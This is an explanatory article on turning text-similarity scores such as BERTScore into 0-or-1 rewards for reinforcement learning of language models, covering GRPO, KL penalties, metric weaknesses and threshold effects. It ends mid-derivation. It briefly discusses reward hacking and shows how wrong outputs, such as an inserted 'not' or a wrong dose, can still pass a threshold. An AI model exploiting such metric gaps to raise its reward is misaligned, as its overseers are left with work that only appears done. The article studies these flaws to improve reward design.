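# Thresholded text-similarity scores as binary rewards in reinforcement learning for text generation

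## Training a text generator with one reward at the end

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied it to language models, which write text one small unit at a time. Language models ordinarily first learn to predict the next word in text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and receives a reward for it.

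The grade can come from people, from a second neural network trained to imitate people's preferences (a reward model), or from a fixed rule. One of the simplest rules scores how similar the finished text is to a stored reference text. If the score reaches a threshold, the model receives a reward of 1; otherwise it receives 0. Few researchers have tested exactly this rule. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that used the similarity score directly as the reward, or that gave a pass-or-fail reward for something else, such as correctly answering a mathematics problem.

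### Writing as a sequence of decisions

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, where a token is a word or a piece of one. An action is the choice of the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. Each new token is added to the end of the text, and the process stops when the model picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward function compares the whole output with the reference text only after the process stops. The policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens.

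*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary reward for mathematics answers. Every token before the end marker gets a reward of 0, and the end marker gets 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the KL penalty explained below, the value of a half-written text (the expected reward from that point on) is therefore the probability that the finished text will pass. The same holds for a similarity score with a threshold, so a good opening counts only if it makes the whole text more likely to pass.

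Researchers tend to call this kind of reward "sparse", but they use the word for different things. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) uses it both for a reward that comes once at the end of a sentence and for the fact that almost every possible sentence is a wrong translation and gets no reward. A reward is terminal if it comes once, after the last token, and binary if it can take only two values. It is sparse if it is zero nearly everywhere, which can mean at nearly every step (sparse over steps) or for nearly every output (sparse over outputs). Every terminal reward is sparse over steps. Whether it is also sparse over outputs depends on the model, the prompt and the strictness of the rule.

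A similarity reward can be terminal without being binary. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards an open-ended answer with its BERTScore, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. BERTScore measures similarity by matching the tokens of two texts by their meaning in context. This reward is graded because the score stays continuous, and it would become binary only with a threshold. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle tokens and text structure, includes a reward that is binary from the start, with 1 for an exactly correct output and 0 for anything else. Such a reward is sparse over outputs for a model that solves one task in a thousand, but not for one that solves nine in ten.

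### From score to reward

The reference text may be a human translation, a newspaper's own summary of its article, or an answer from another language model. Several scores can compare the output with it. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, common in summarization, measures how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the output. Embedding cosine uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BERTScore applies the cosine to individual token vectors instead of vectors for whole texts.

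Write y for the output, y* for the reference text, s for the similarity score and τ for the threshold. The thresholded reward is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(y, y^*) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The reference text is "Trees stop producing chlorophyll, so yellow pigments already in the leaf become visible", and τ is 0.85. The model writes four answers, for which the scores below are invented:

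| Output | Score s | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. Trees stop making chlorophyll, so yellow pigments already in the leaf show. | 0.88 | 1 |
| B. The green breaks down and uncovers a yellow that was there all summer. | 0.84 | 0 |
| C. The tree is getting ready for winter. | 0.79 | 0 |
| D. Autumn is my favourite season. | 0.61 | 0 |

Answer B is about as correct as answer A, but it uses different words, so its score falls 0.01 below the threshold. It receives the same reward as a remark that does not address the question.

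### From reward to new probabilities

The trainer now has to turn these numbers into a change in the model. Most methods build on the policy gradient, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, give in essentially this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

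Here x is the prompt, π_θ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, and J is the expected reward. In each step, the model writes a text, and training shifts the parameters in proportion to the reward, in the direction that makes that text more probable. Averaged over many samples, these steps raise the expected reward.

The formula uses the reward only as a number, so training doesn't require differentiating the similarity score. A thresholded reward depends on this. It is flat as a function of the score except for one jump, so its slope gives no training signal. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric, notes that the score is differentiable and could be used directly as a training loss, but a thresholded score can't be used this way.

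The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the single reward multiplies every token's term by the same number. In answer A, "chlorophyll" and "so" get the same weight, and the reward does not indicate which words brought the text over the threshold.

With raw rewards of 0 and 1, a failed output leaves the model unchanged and a passing output becomes more probable. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, and call the difference the advantage. Outputs that score below the baseline then become less probable. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured the effect of a baseline while adapting a German-to-English translation model to a new kind of text, with BLEU as a graded reward. The model scored 22.6 BLEU on test sentences without a baseline and 24.5 with a running average as the baseline.

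Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward at each token, a difficult task when only the last token has one. GRPO needs no such network. It samples a group of G outputs and gives every token of output i the advantage

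$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For the four answers about leaves, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so answer A has an advantage of 1.73 and B, C and D have −0.58 each. If the scores themselves were used as rewards, the advantages would be 0.97, 0.58, 0.10 and −1.65, respectively. The update would then make B more probable, whereas the update with thresholded rewards makes B less probable, by the same factor as D.

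Adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves the graded advantages unchanged, because the mean rises by the same amount. Under the threshold, B and C would now pass, and only D would have a negative advantage. Scoring every output too high by the same amount therefore doesn't affect graded GRPO, but it matters a great deal for thresholded GRPO. If all four outputs pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

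Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started from. Its size depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ramamurthy and colleagues showed why this penalty can help, using a task where the model continued film reviews in a positive tone and the reward came from a sentiment classifier, not a text-similarity score. Without the penalty, the reward rose easily, but the text became less natural, as measured by its lower probability under a separate language model.

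Developers have since moved towards a weak penalty or none. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, with 64 outputs per prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later system from the same company, used 0.001 and 16 outputs. Every 400 steps, its developers also replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved overall. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration, and the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used implementation of GRPO gives β = 0 as the default. Without the penalty, almost nothing besides the similarity score discourages odd text that happens to pass.

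### How similarity scores became rewards

Next-word training has two weaknesses that drew researchers in translation and summarization to reinforcement learning. It scores a model token by token, whereas people judge whole sentences. It also has the model continue only text that people wrote, so the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues made this case in 2015. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that the reward in reinforcement learning can be any quality measure, including non-differentiable ones such as BLEU. It reports that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments, but that stronger translation systems were hard to improve with it. It also cites a large study from 2016 in which the gains in BLEU did not show up when people judged the translations.

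BLEU and ROUGE count matching words, so they penalize paraphrases. In *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) raised the same objection to next-word training, which penalizes a model for writing "film" where the reference has "movie". They further trained BERT, a neural network that reads text in both directions, on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. For example, a man playing a guitar and a girl playing a guitar rate 2.8, while two sentences about a panda eating bamboo, one slightly wordier, rate 4.2. They divided BERT's estimated rating by five and used the result as a graded reward at the end of each output from a small German-to-English translation model that had already had ordinary training.

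BLEU rose on all four test sets, for instance from 16.4 to 18.3 on one set of image captions and from 13.4 to 14.6 on one set of TED talks. A reward based on word overlap reached 20.1 and 14.6 on the same sets, which is unsurprising because BLEU also measures word overlap. No people judged the translations, and the outputs contained few of the paraphrases that the method was supposed to allow. Some outputs also failed to stop. Yasui and colleagues thought this was probably because they had removed the end-of-sentence token before scoring, so the final action, which ends the text, did not properly influence the reward.

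Later in 2019, Li, Lei and colleagues used BERTScore itself as a graded reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*. Crowdworkers compared the resulting one-sentence news summaries with those of a model trained on both ROUGE and next-word prediction. They found the BERTScore model's summary more fluent in 45.4 percent of cases and less fluent in 28.8 percent.

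*BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) avoids a terminal reward by splitting the total reward into one contribution per word. It compares each word's embedding, the vector that BERT assigns to the word in its context, with embeddings from a whole corpus of reference sentences. Each contribution has the form exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two embeddings. A small γ gives near misses almost full credit. As γ grows without limit, this graded reward becomes all-or-nothing, with credit only for an exact match.

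The task was hard because the model had to produce short sentences in the style of a collection of books without a prompt. The BERT reward alone led to endless function words and punctuation, so the researchers mixed it with BLEU, giving BERT a quarter of the weight. They evaluated the output by its perplexity under the language model GPT-2, which is lower for text that GPT-2 finds more predictable. The mixture scored 118, compared with 224 for BLEU alone and 111 for real sentences. But the model had collapsed into a few templates, and direct speech appeared in 95 percent of its sentences, against 40 percent in the data. Predictable text gets a low perplexity even when it is monotonous, so the score of 118 overstates the quality of the output.

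### Doubts about the reward, and the revival in 2025

Choshen and colleagues tested whether the reward contributed to the improvement from training. They trained a German-to-English translation model with a reward based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward should have no effect on training, because its expected policy gradient is zero. But each update uses only a few samples, and most of those are tokens the model already favoured. Choshen and colleagues found that a single update was far more likely to raise the probability of the top tokens than to lower it. They named this the peakiness effect. A more peaked distribution can improve BLEU by itself. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the best token became the most probable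 one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real translation model, when the right token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly improves choices that were already nearly right.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test under wider conditions. When they trained on the kind of text the model already knew, using BLEU as the reward improved the score by at most about half a point, much as Choshen and colleagues had found. When they moved the model to a new domain, a constant reward improved the score by at most 0.1 points, even after they lowered the learning rate. Informative rewards improved it by up to 4.5 points with the policy gradient and 6.7 with a method that compares five samples per sentence. The two studies are compatible because the reward matters when the model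 has something left to learn from it. Both used graded BLEU rewards and measured success in BLEU, so neither shows whether readers would have noticed a difference.

The constant-reward effect cannot occur in GRPO, because the advantages are all zero when every output in a group gets the same reward. Noise in the rewards could still sharpen the model's output distribution. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checked for this while using BLEU as a graded GRPO reward. On benchmarks graded by language models, random rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 34.3 to 35.3, while BLEU raised it to 44.6.

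Metric rewards came back because simpler rules had succeeded in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* trained a model with GRPO, rewarding it for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The paper avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward stands for, and because retraining them takes a great deal of computation. A check that took little computation, applied only at the end of the output, was evidently enough, provided the starting model was good.

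Summaries, explanations and conversations have no single correct answer to check against, and similarity to a reference text is the closest easy-to-compute substitute. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that GRPO works with any numerical reward and so suits tasks where quality is a matter of degree. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) applies GRPO to models that respond to speech, and compares several reward functions by BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. A threshold gives the similarity score the same 0-or-1 form as a check of a mathematics answer, but does not make it the same kind of rule. BERTScore depends on a neural network, so the concern that led DeepSeek to avoid learned graders may also apply to it.

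## What BERTScore measures and what it overlooks

Scores that count shared words can rank a wrong sentence above a right one. *BERTScore* gives an example with the reference text "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one word but means the same thing. BERTScore compares vectors, so "imported" can count as a near match for "foreign".

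Comparing vectors has its own weaknesses, and applying a threshold turns them into two kinds of wrong reward: a false pass, when a bad text reaches the threshold, and a false fail, when a good text does not. Both errors come from how the score is calculated.

### From word vectors to a score

BERTScore first uses an encoder, such as BERT, to give each token a vector that depends on its context, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The encoder processes the output and the reference text separately. BERTScore then calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors of every output token and every reference token.

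Next comes greedy matching. Each token takes the highest cosine it can find in the other text, regardless of what the other tokens have taken. Write h_i for the vectors of the m output tokens and h*_j for those of the k reference tokens. Precision (P) averages the best matches of the output tokens, recall (R) averages those of the reference tokens, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(h_i, h^*_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_i \cos(h_i, h^*_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

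Precision falls when the output contains material that the reference text lacks. Recall falls when the output leaves something out.

As an illustration, take the reference text "Prices rose sharply" and the output "Prices climbed higher", with each word as one token. The cosines are invented:

| Output token | Prices | rose | sharply | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
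| climbed | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| higher | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| **Best match** | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 | |

Precision is the average of the last column, 0.913. Recall is the average of the bottom row, 0.897. F1 is 0.905, so with a threshold of 0.90 the output receives a reward of 1.

The scorer can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token w is its inverse document frequency (idf), calculated over a collection of M reference texts:

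$$\operatorname{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of reference texts that contain } w}{M}\right)$$

With idf weighting, a word that occurs in every text has a weight of zero. If "sharply" had twice the weight of the other two words in the example, recall would fall from 0.897 to 0.870. Because the weights are calculated from a particular collection of texts, the same pair of texts can receive different scores in different datasets. *BERTScore* found that idf weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation, and most of its experiments leave it off.

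An encoder is a stack of layers, each producing its own vectors, so the user must also choose a layer. BERTScore's developers compared layers by how well their scores agreed with human ratings of translations. Middle layers tended to work best, and agreement dropped in the last few. The developers chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the encoder they recommend for English, and layer 9 of 12 for a smaller BERT model. BERTScore's recommended settings therefore depend on human ratings, although the metric is not trained on them.

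The calculation is fast enough for a training loop. The researchers scored about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

### Why a threshold needs a scale

A cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but in practice raw BERTScores fall in a much narrower band, often near the top of that range. "BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" suggests that this may be due to the geometry that encoders learn. If most vectors point in broadly similar directions, even unrelated tokens have a high cosine. Greedy matching raises the score further because it counts only the best match for each token.

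To make the numbers easier to read, the *BERTScore* researchers introduced baseline rescaling. For each language and encoder, they made a million pairs of random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the scores of these unrelated pairs. They called the average b and rescaled each score s as

$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

An average unrelated pair now scores 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. The order of the scores stays the same.

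The right threshold depends on whether the scores are raw or rescaled. If the baseline b is 0.85, a raw threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a rescaled threshold of (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.15, or 0.33. A raw threshold of 0.85 would pass an average pair of unrelated sentences. If a trainer turns on rescaling but leaves the threshold at 0.90, an output needs a raw score of 0.985 to pass, which in practice means nearly copying the reference text.

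Published scores show how far apart the scales can be. The researchers scored several existing translation systems both ways, with one encoder for German and French output and another for English output. The values of b below follow from their two columns of scores:

| Translation system | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.61 |
| English to French | 0.890 | 0.706 | 0.63 |
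| German to English | 0.943 | 0.664 | 0.83 |

A raw threshold of 0.90 is below the average score of the German-to-English system and above the averages of the other two. After rescaling, however, the French system has the highest score. A raw 0.90 corresponds to a rescaled score of about 0.41 with the English encoder and about 0.74 with the encoder for German, which makes the threshold much stricter for German. Readers therefore cannot tell how strict a threshold of 0.90 is unless the paper specifies the encoder, the layer and the rescaling.

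Two papers from 2026 show that the settings still vary. The graded reward in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* uses the encoder DeBERTa-XLarge-MNLI, without idf weighting or rescaling. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use the same encoder for a task in which a model reconstructs a text from another language model's internal activations. They take the vectors from layer 40, leave out idf weighting, and apply the English baseline rescaling. They then stretch the rescaled scores so that 0.1042, the 5th percentile among 240,000 candidate texts, becomes 0 and 0.8528, the 95th percentile, becomes 1. A score of 0.5 on their final scale is 0.48 on the ordinary rescaled scale, and neither can be compared directly with a raw score from the role-playing paper.

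The difference matters little in these two papers because neither uses a threshold. The role-playing system standardizes scores within each group of outputs, as GRPO does, which cancels any shift or stretch of the scale. Zhao and colleagues use the scores mainly to pick a better and a worse text from eight candidates, and rescaling does not change the candidates' order. With a fixed threshold, the same change of settings could turn most passes into fails.

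The encoder used in both papers had extra training on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *BERTScore* reports that this kind of training could improve agreement with human ratings and make the score more robust to sentences with swapped words. The score is still an average of the best matches between individual tokens, so the training does not make BERTScore a test of whether two texts agree.

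### When several words claim the same match

In the example about prices, "climbed" and "higher" both had "rose" as their best match, and both received full credit. Jin and Gildea, in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, argue that matching several words to the same reference word gives outputs excess credit, especially when the outputs repeat themselves. BLEU guards against this by limiting how often a word in the reference text can count as matched, but BERTScore's precision has no such limit.

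Their main alternative matches tokens one to one, choosing the pairs that minimize the total cosine distance (one minus the cosine). In the example, "higher" must now pair with "sharply", at 0.79. Precision, recall and F1 all become 0.897, just below a threshold of 0.90, so the reward changes from 1 to 0.

Repetition makes the difference between greedy and one-to-one matching much larger. Suppose a model writes the reference text twice and, for simplicity, that the repetition leaves the token vectors unchanged. Greedy matching gives a perfect score of 1. Under one-to-one matching, half of the output tokens are unmatched and count as zero, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

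Jin and Gildea also tried a softer version based on earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another. A token can then divide its weight among several tokens in the other text, but each token's total weight is fixed.

They tested the three kinds of matching as graded rewards, without a threshold. The task was to write a sentence from an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom in a sentence. They trained a small T5 language model, with 60 million parameters, on about 36,000 pairs of graphs and sentences. Ordinary next-word training had a weight of 0.7 in the objective, and reinforcement learning had a weight of 0.3. They evaluated the results with several automatic metrics, including BLEU and BLEURT, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings:

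| Training | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| With BLEU as reward | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| With greedy matching as reward | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| With earth mover's matching as reward | 36.91 | 55.96 |
| With one-to-one matching as reward | 37.65 | 57.01 |

Training with the greedy reward gave worse results than using no reinforcement learning. The one-to-one matching reward did best on both metrics, even beating the BLEU reward on BLEU. The model trained with it kept improving on the development data long after epoch 18, when the model trained only on next-word prediction began to overfit.

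Jin and Gildea print a sentence from the greedy model in which a bacterium was "not known to die of all the bacteriums". They suggest that the reward may have encouraged the repeated word, but a single sentence is weak evidence, and the model with only next-word training also wrote "bacteriums". No people rated the outputs systematically. The rewards also used the T5 model's own lowest-level token vectors instead of BERT's contextual vectors, so the experiment is a better test of greedy matching than of BERTScore as normally used.

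*BERTScore* had earlier compared greedy matching with earth mover's distance by how well each agreed with human ratings of existing translations, and found no consistent advantage for earth mover's distance. For German-to-English translations with the basic settings, the correlation was 0.680 with greedy matching and 0.655 or 0.661 with the two alternatives. Both findings can be right, because ordinary translations seldom repeat themselves, so the missing limit rarely matters when the texts are fixed. During training, the model can move towards whatever texts earn a high reward.

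### Small changes that alter the meaning

Because BERTScore is an average, one wrong word among many correct ones lowers the score only slightly, even if that word is crucial to the meaning. In a text of 100 tokens, if one token's best-match similarity falls from 1 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the score drops by 0.001.

Suppose the reference text is "The vaccine is safe for children under five who have mild asthma", and the model inserts "not" before "safe". The extra word changes the context of the others, so suppose their cosine similarities fall to 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.80. With these invented numbers, F1 is 0.96. Now suppose "Take 5 mg twice a day with food" becomes "Take 50 mg twice a day with food". If "50" matches "5" at 0.90 and the other seven tokens match at 0.98, F1 is 0.97. Both incorrect outputs would pass a threshold of 0.95.

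Measurements on real translations point the same way. The *BERTScore* researchers took 560 German-to-English translations with human ratings and ranked them from most to least similar to their reference texts, once by the human ratings and once by BERTScore. These are some of the pairs on which the two rankings disagreed most:

| Reference text | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|---|
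| lack of knowledge of "the German language" | lack of knowledge of "English" | 558 | 131 |
| "On Monday night" | "in the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 |
| a car "still running in the driveway" | a car "still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 |
| "multiple variables at play" | "several variables play a role" | 30 | 446 |
| men are "the majority of staff" | men "predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 |
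| "about 5ft 11in tall" | "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 |

People ranked the confusion of German with English third from the bottom, but BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter, along with the wrong day. The researchers concluded that the metric has difficulty detecting factual errors. They chose these examples because the disagreement was large, so the table doesn't show how common such errors are.

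*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) reports that BERTScore can detect when a text differs from its reference in important content words, but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the two texts have similar wording or style. This weakness matters for a reward because a model learning to match reference texts will tend to produce more and more text that resembles them in wording or style.

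Swapped roles are a harder test, because every word of the reference text is still present. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so their vectors can differ only through the effect of context. *BERTScore* uses 667 examples built by swapping words in this way and reports how often a randomly drawn true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, which guessing would get right half the time.

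On word-swapped pairs of questions, BERTScore was right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent on ordinary pairs. BLEU fell from 70.7 to 52.7 percent, close to guessing. Using context therefore gives BERTScore a real advantage over word overlap, but it still gets nearly one in three comparisons wrong. A BERT classifier trained on word-swapped examples reached 83.1 percent, so a similar network can learn much of what BERTScore misses if it is trained for the problem.

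The cost of an omission can also depend on what the reader needs the text for. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, studied language models that simulate an environment in text, for example by predicting the next page of a web shop after a program has clicked a button. They edited 100 correct descriptions in several ways and calculated the average BERTScore between the edited and original versions:

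| Edit | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Remove the item needed for the next action | 0.974 |
| Shuffle the content | 0.953 |
| Add irrelevant content | 0.892 |
| Remove irrelevant content | 0.859 |
| Add random noise | 0.666 |

The most damaging omission received the highest score. A threshold of 0.90 on these averages would pass the page without the needed product and fail the pages with harmless additions or omissions. Baseline rescaling would not change the order of the scores, although the threshold would have to be adjusted.

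An agent's choices confirmed that the missing item mattered. After the removal of irrelevant content, the agent chose the same next action as on the original page in 60 percent of cases. After the removal of the needed item, it did so in 37 percent. (Even with an unchanged page, the figure was only 74 percent, so the measure is noisy.)

The scores largely follow the amount of text that changed. Word overlap with the original was 0.961 after the needed item was removed and 0.803 after irrelevant content was removed, which suggests that the harmless edit deleted more. The comparison therefore does not separate importance from length, but a similarity reward would also have to score texts that differ in both. When GPT-4o compared the content without knowing the next action, it also scored the page without the needed item higher, by 0.824 to 0.466. The problem is therefore not limited to BERTScore,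 since even a capable language model can miss the one detail a task depends on when it makes a general comparison of content.

### Correct answers that score low

The second half of the table of translations shows the opposite error. People ranked "several variables play a role" 30th of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 446th. It ranked the height in metres even lower, at 551st, because recognizing it as correct requires converting units. BERTScore handles synonyms better than word overlap does, but it can still score a rephrased sentence or an equivalent quantity too low.

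No BERTScore threshold can pass the good paraphrase ranked 446th and also reject the translation ranked 131st, which confuses German with English. Human labels can help choose the threshold that best balances false passes against false fails, but they cannot change the order in which BERTScore ranks the texts.

Additional reference texts can change that order. When several are available, BERTScore compares the output with each one and keeps the highest score. A reference text that gives the height in metres would therefore raise that translation's score. However, a wrong answer is also more likely to closely match one of several reference texts, so the threshold may need to rise.

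Length causes a different kind of false fail. Suppose a reference text has 10 tokens, and a correct answer covers all of them with cosines of 0.95 but adds explanation. Suppose also that each extra token finds some match at 0.80, as can easily happen when raw cosines are high. In this illustration, the result depends on the length of the answer and on the kind of matching:

| Length of answer | F1, greedy matching | F1, one-to-one matching |
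|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 tokens | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 40 tokens | 0.89 | 0.38 |

With greedy matching and a threshold of 0.90, the 20-token answer passes and the 40-token answer fails, even if everything in the longer answer is true. One-to-one matching is much stricter because every extra token counts as zero. This prevents a model from earning credit through repetition, but it also penalizes a useful explanation that is missing from the reference text.

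Using recall alone would remove the penalty for length, and for some tasks recall agrees better with human judgments. *BERTScore* reports an evaluation of 12 image-captioning systems that compared each system's average score with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. The paper suggests that people mainly wanted captions to mention the important objects in the picture. But if recall were the reward, a model could add any number of false statements to a correct answer and still pass, provided that the additions did not change the vectors of the correct part too much.

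## What a threshold does to the training objective

Training raises the average reward over everything the model might write, so a threshold matters mainly through its effect on that average.

### One point on a curve

Take one prompt and let the policy write many outputs for it. The pass rate p(τ) is the probability that an output scores at least τ. Passing outputs earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the expected thresholded reward is the pass rate itself:

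$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 \cdot p(\tau) + 0 \cdot (1 - p(\tau)) = p(\tau)$$

The expected graded reward depends on the pass rate at every threshold. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that for scores between 0 and 1 it equals the area under the curve of pass rates:

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

A text that scores 0.88 passes every threshold from 0 to 0.88, so it contributes 0.88 to the area. Suppose the model writes the four answers about autumn leaves equally often, with scores of 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.61. The pass rate is 1 up to a threshold of 0.61, then 0.75 up to 0.79, 0.5 up to 0.84, 0.25 up to 0.88, and 0 beyond that. The area is 0.61 + 0.135 + 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.78, which is also the average of the four scores. If a trainer sets τ at 0.85, the objective is only the pass rate at that threshold, 0.25.

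Improving an answer has no effect on the objective if its score stays below the threshold or was already above it. If the model replaces every "Autumn is my favourite season" with the answer that scored 0.84, its average score rises by almost 0.06, but its pass rate stays at 0.25. Above the threshold, a model whose answers all score 0.86 has the same pass rate of 1 as a model whose answers all score 0.97.

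A fixed threshold discards this information, but a binary reward does not have to. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a binary label that equals 1 with probability equal to the score, so a text scoring 0.88 earns the reward 88 percent of the time. This is equivalent to drawing a new threshold at random for every text. The expected reward is then the average score, although individual rewards are noisier.

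A fixed threshold can still raise the average score faster than a graded reward would. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that produce random scores between 0 and 1. One option's scores average 0.9 and are rarely far from that. The other 99 options also vary randomly, but their scores average 0.5 and cluster near 0 and near 1. The learner tries all the options equally often and then imitates the choices that led to success.

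With the random labels, the good option succeeds 1.8 times as often as any other. With a threshold of 0.75, it succeeds about 97 percent of the time, against about 33 percent for a typical volatile option, so the learner shifts towards it faster. With a threshold of 0.98, the figures are about 5 and 9 percent, and the learner shifts towards the volatile options. (These percentages follow from the distributions that Russo specifies, with a shape parameter of 0.5 for the typical option.)

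In text generation, the same opening can lead to answers with different scores. A very strict threshold favours openings that occasionally lead to a near-perfect match over openings that reliably lead to a good one. Training with such a threshold can therefore lower the average score, even if the score measures quality perfectly.

### How much each prompt counts

The training objective has to combine the pass rates of many prompts. The plain policy gradient maximizes their average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate instead. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight it would get under the plain policy gradient.

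MaxRL makes a small change to the plain policy gradient. It still adds up the contributions of the passing outputs, but divides by the number of passing outputs instead of the total number of samples. The paper proves that the gradient of ln p is the average contribution of the passing outputs alone, so the method resembles ordinary training on texts that passed.

GRPO also changes the weights, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a binary reward this is √(p(1 − p)), as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out. The three methods therefore multiply the gradient of the pass rate by different amounts:

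| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives extra weight both to prompts that nearly always pass and to those that nearly always fail. On mathematics problems with a correctness reward, MaxRL used extra test-time samples up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO did. But MaxRL's objective uses the logarithm of the pass rate at a single threshold, so it still ignores differences between scores on the same side of that threshold. It also makes no update when none of the sampled outputs pass.

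### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many different policies can have the same pass rate, and the KL penalty chooses among them. Write π₀ for the starting model and p for its pass rate. The trainer maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

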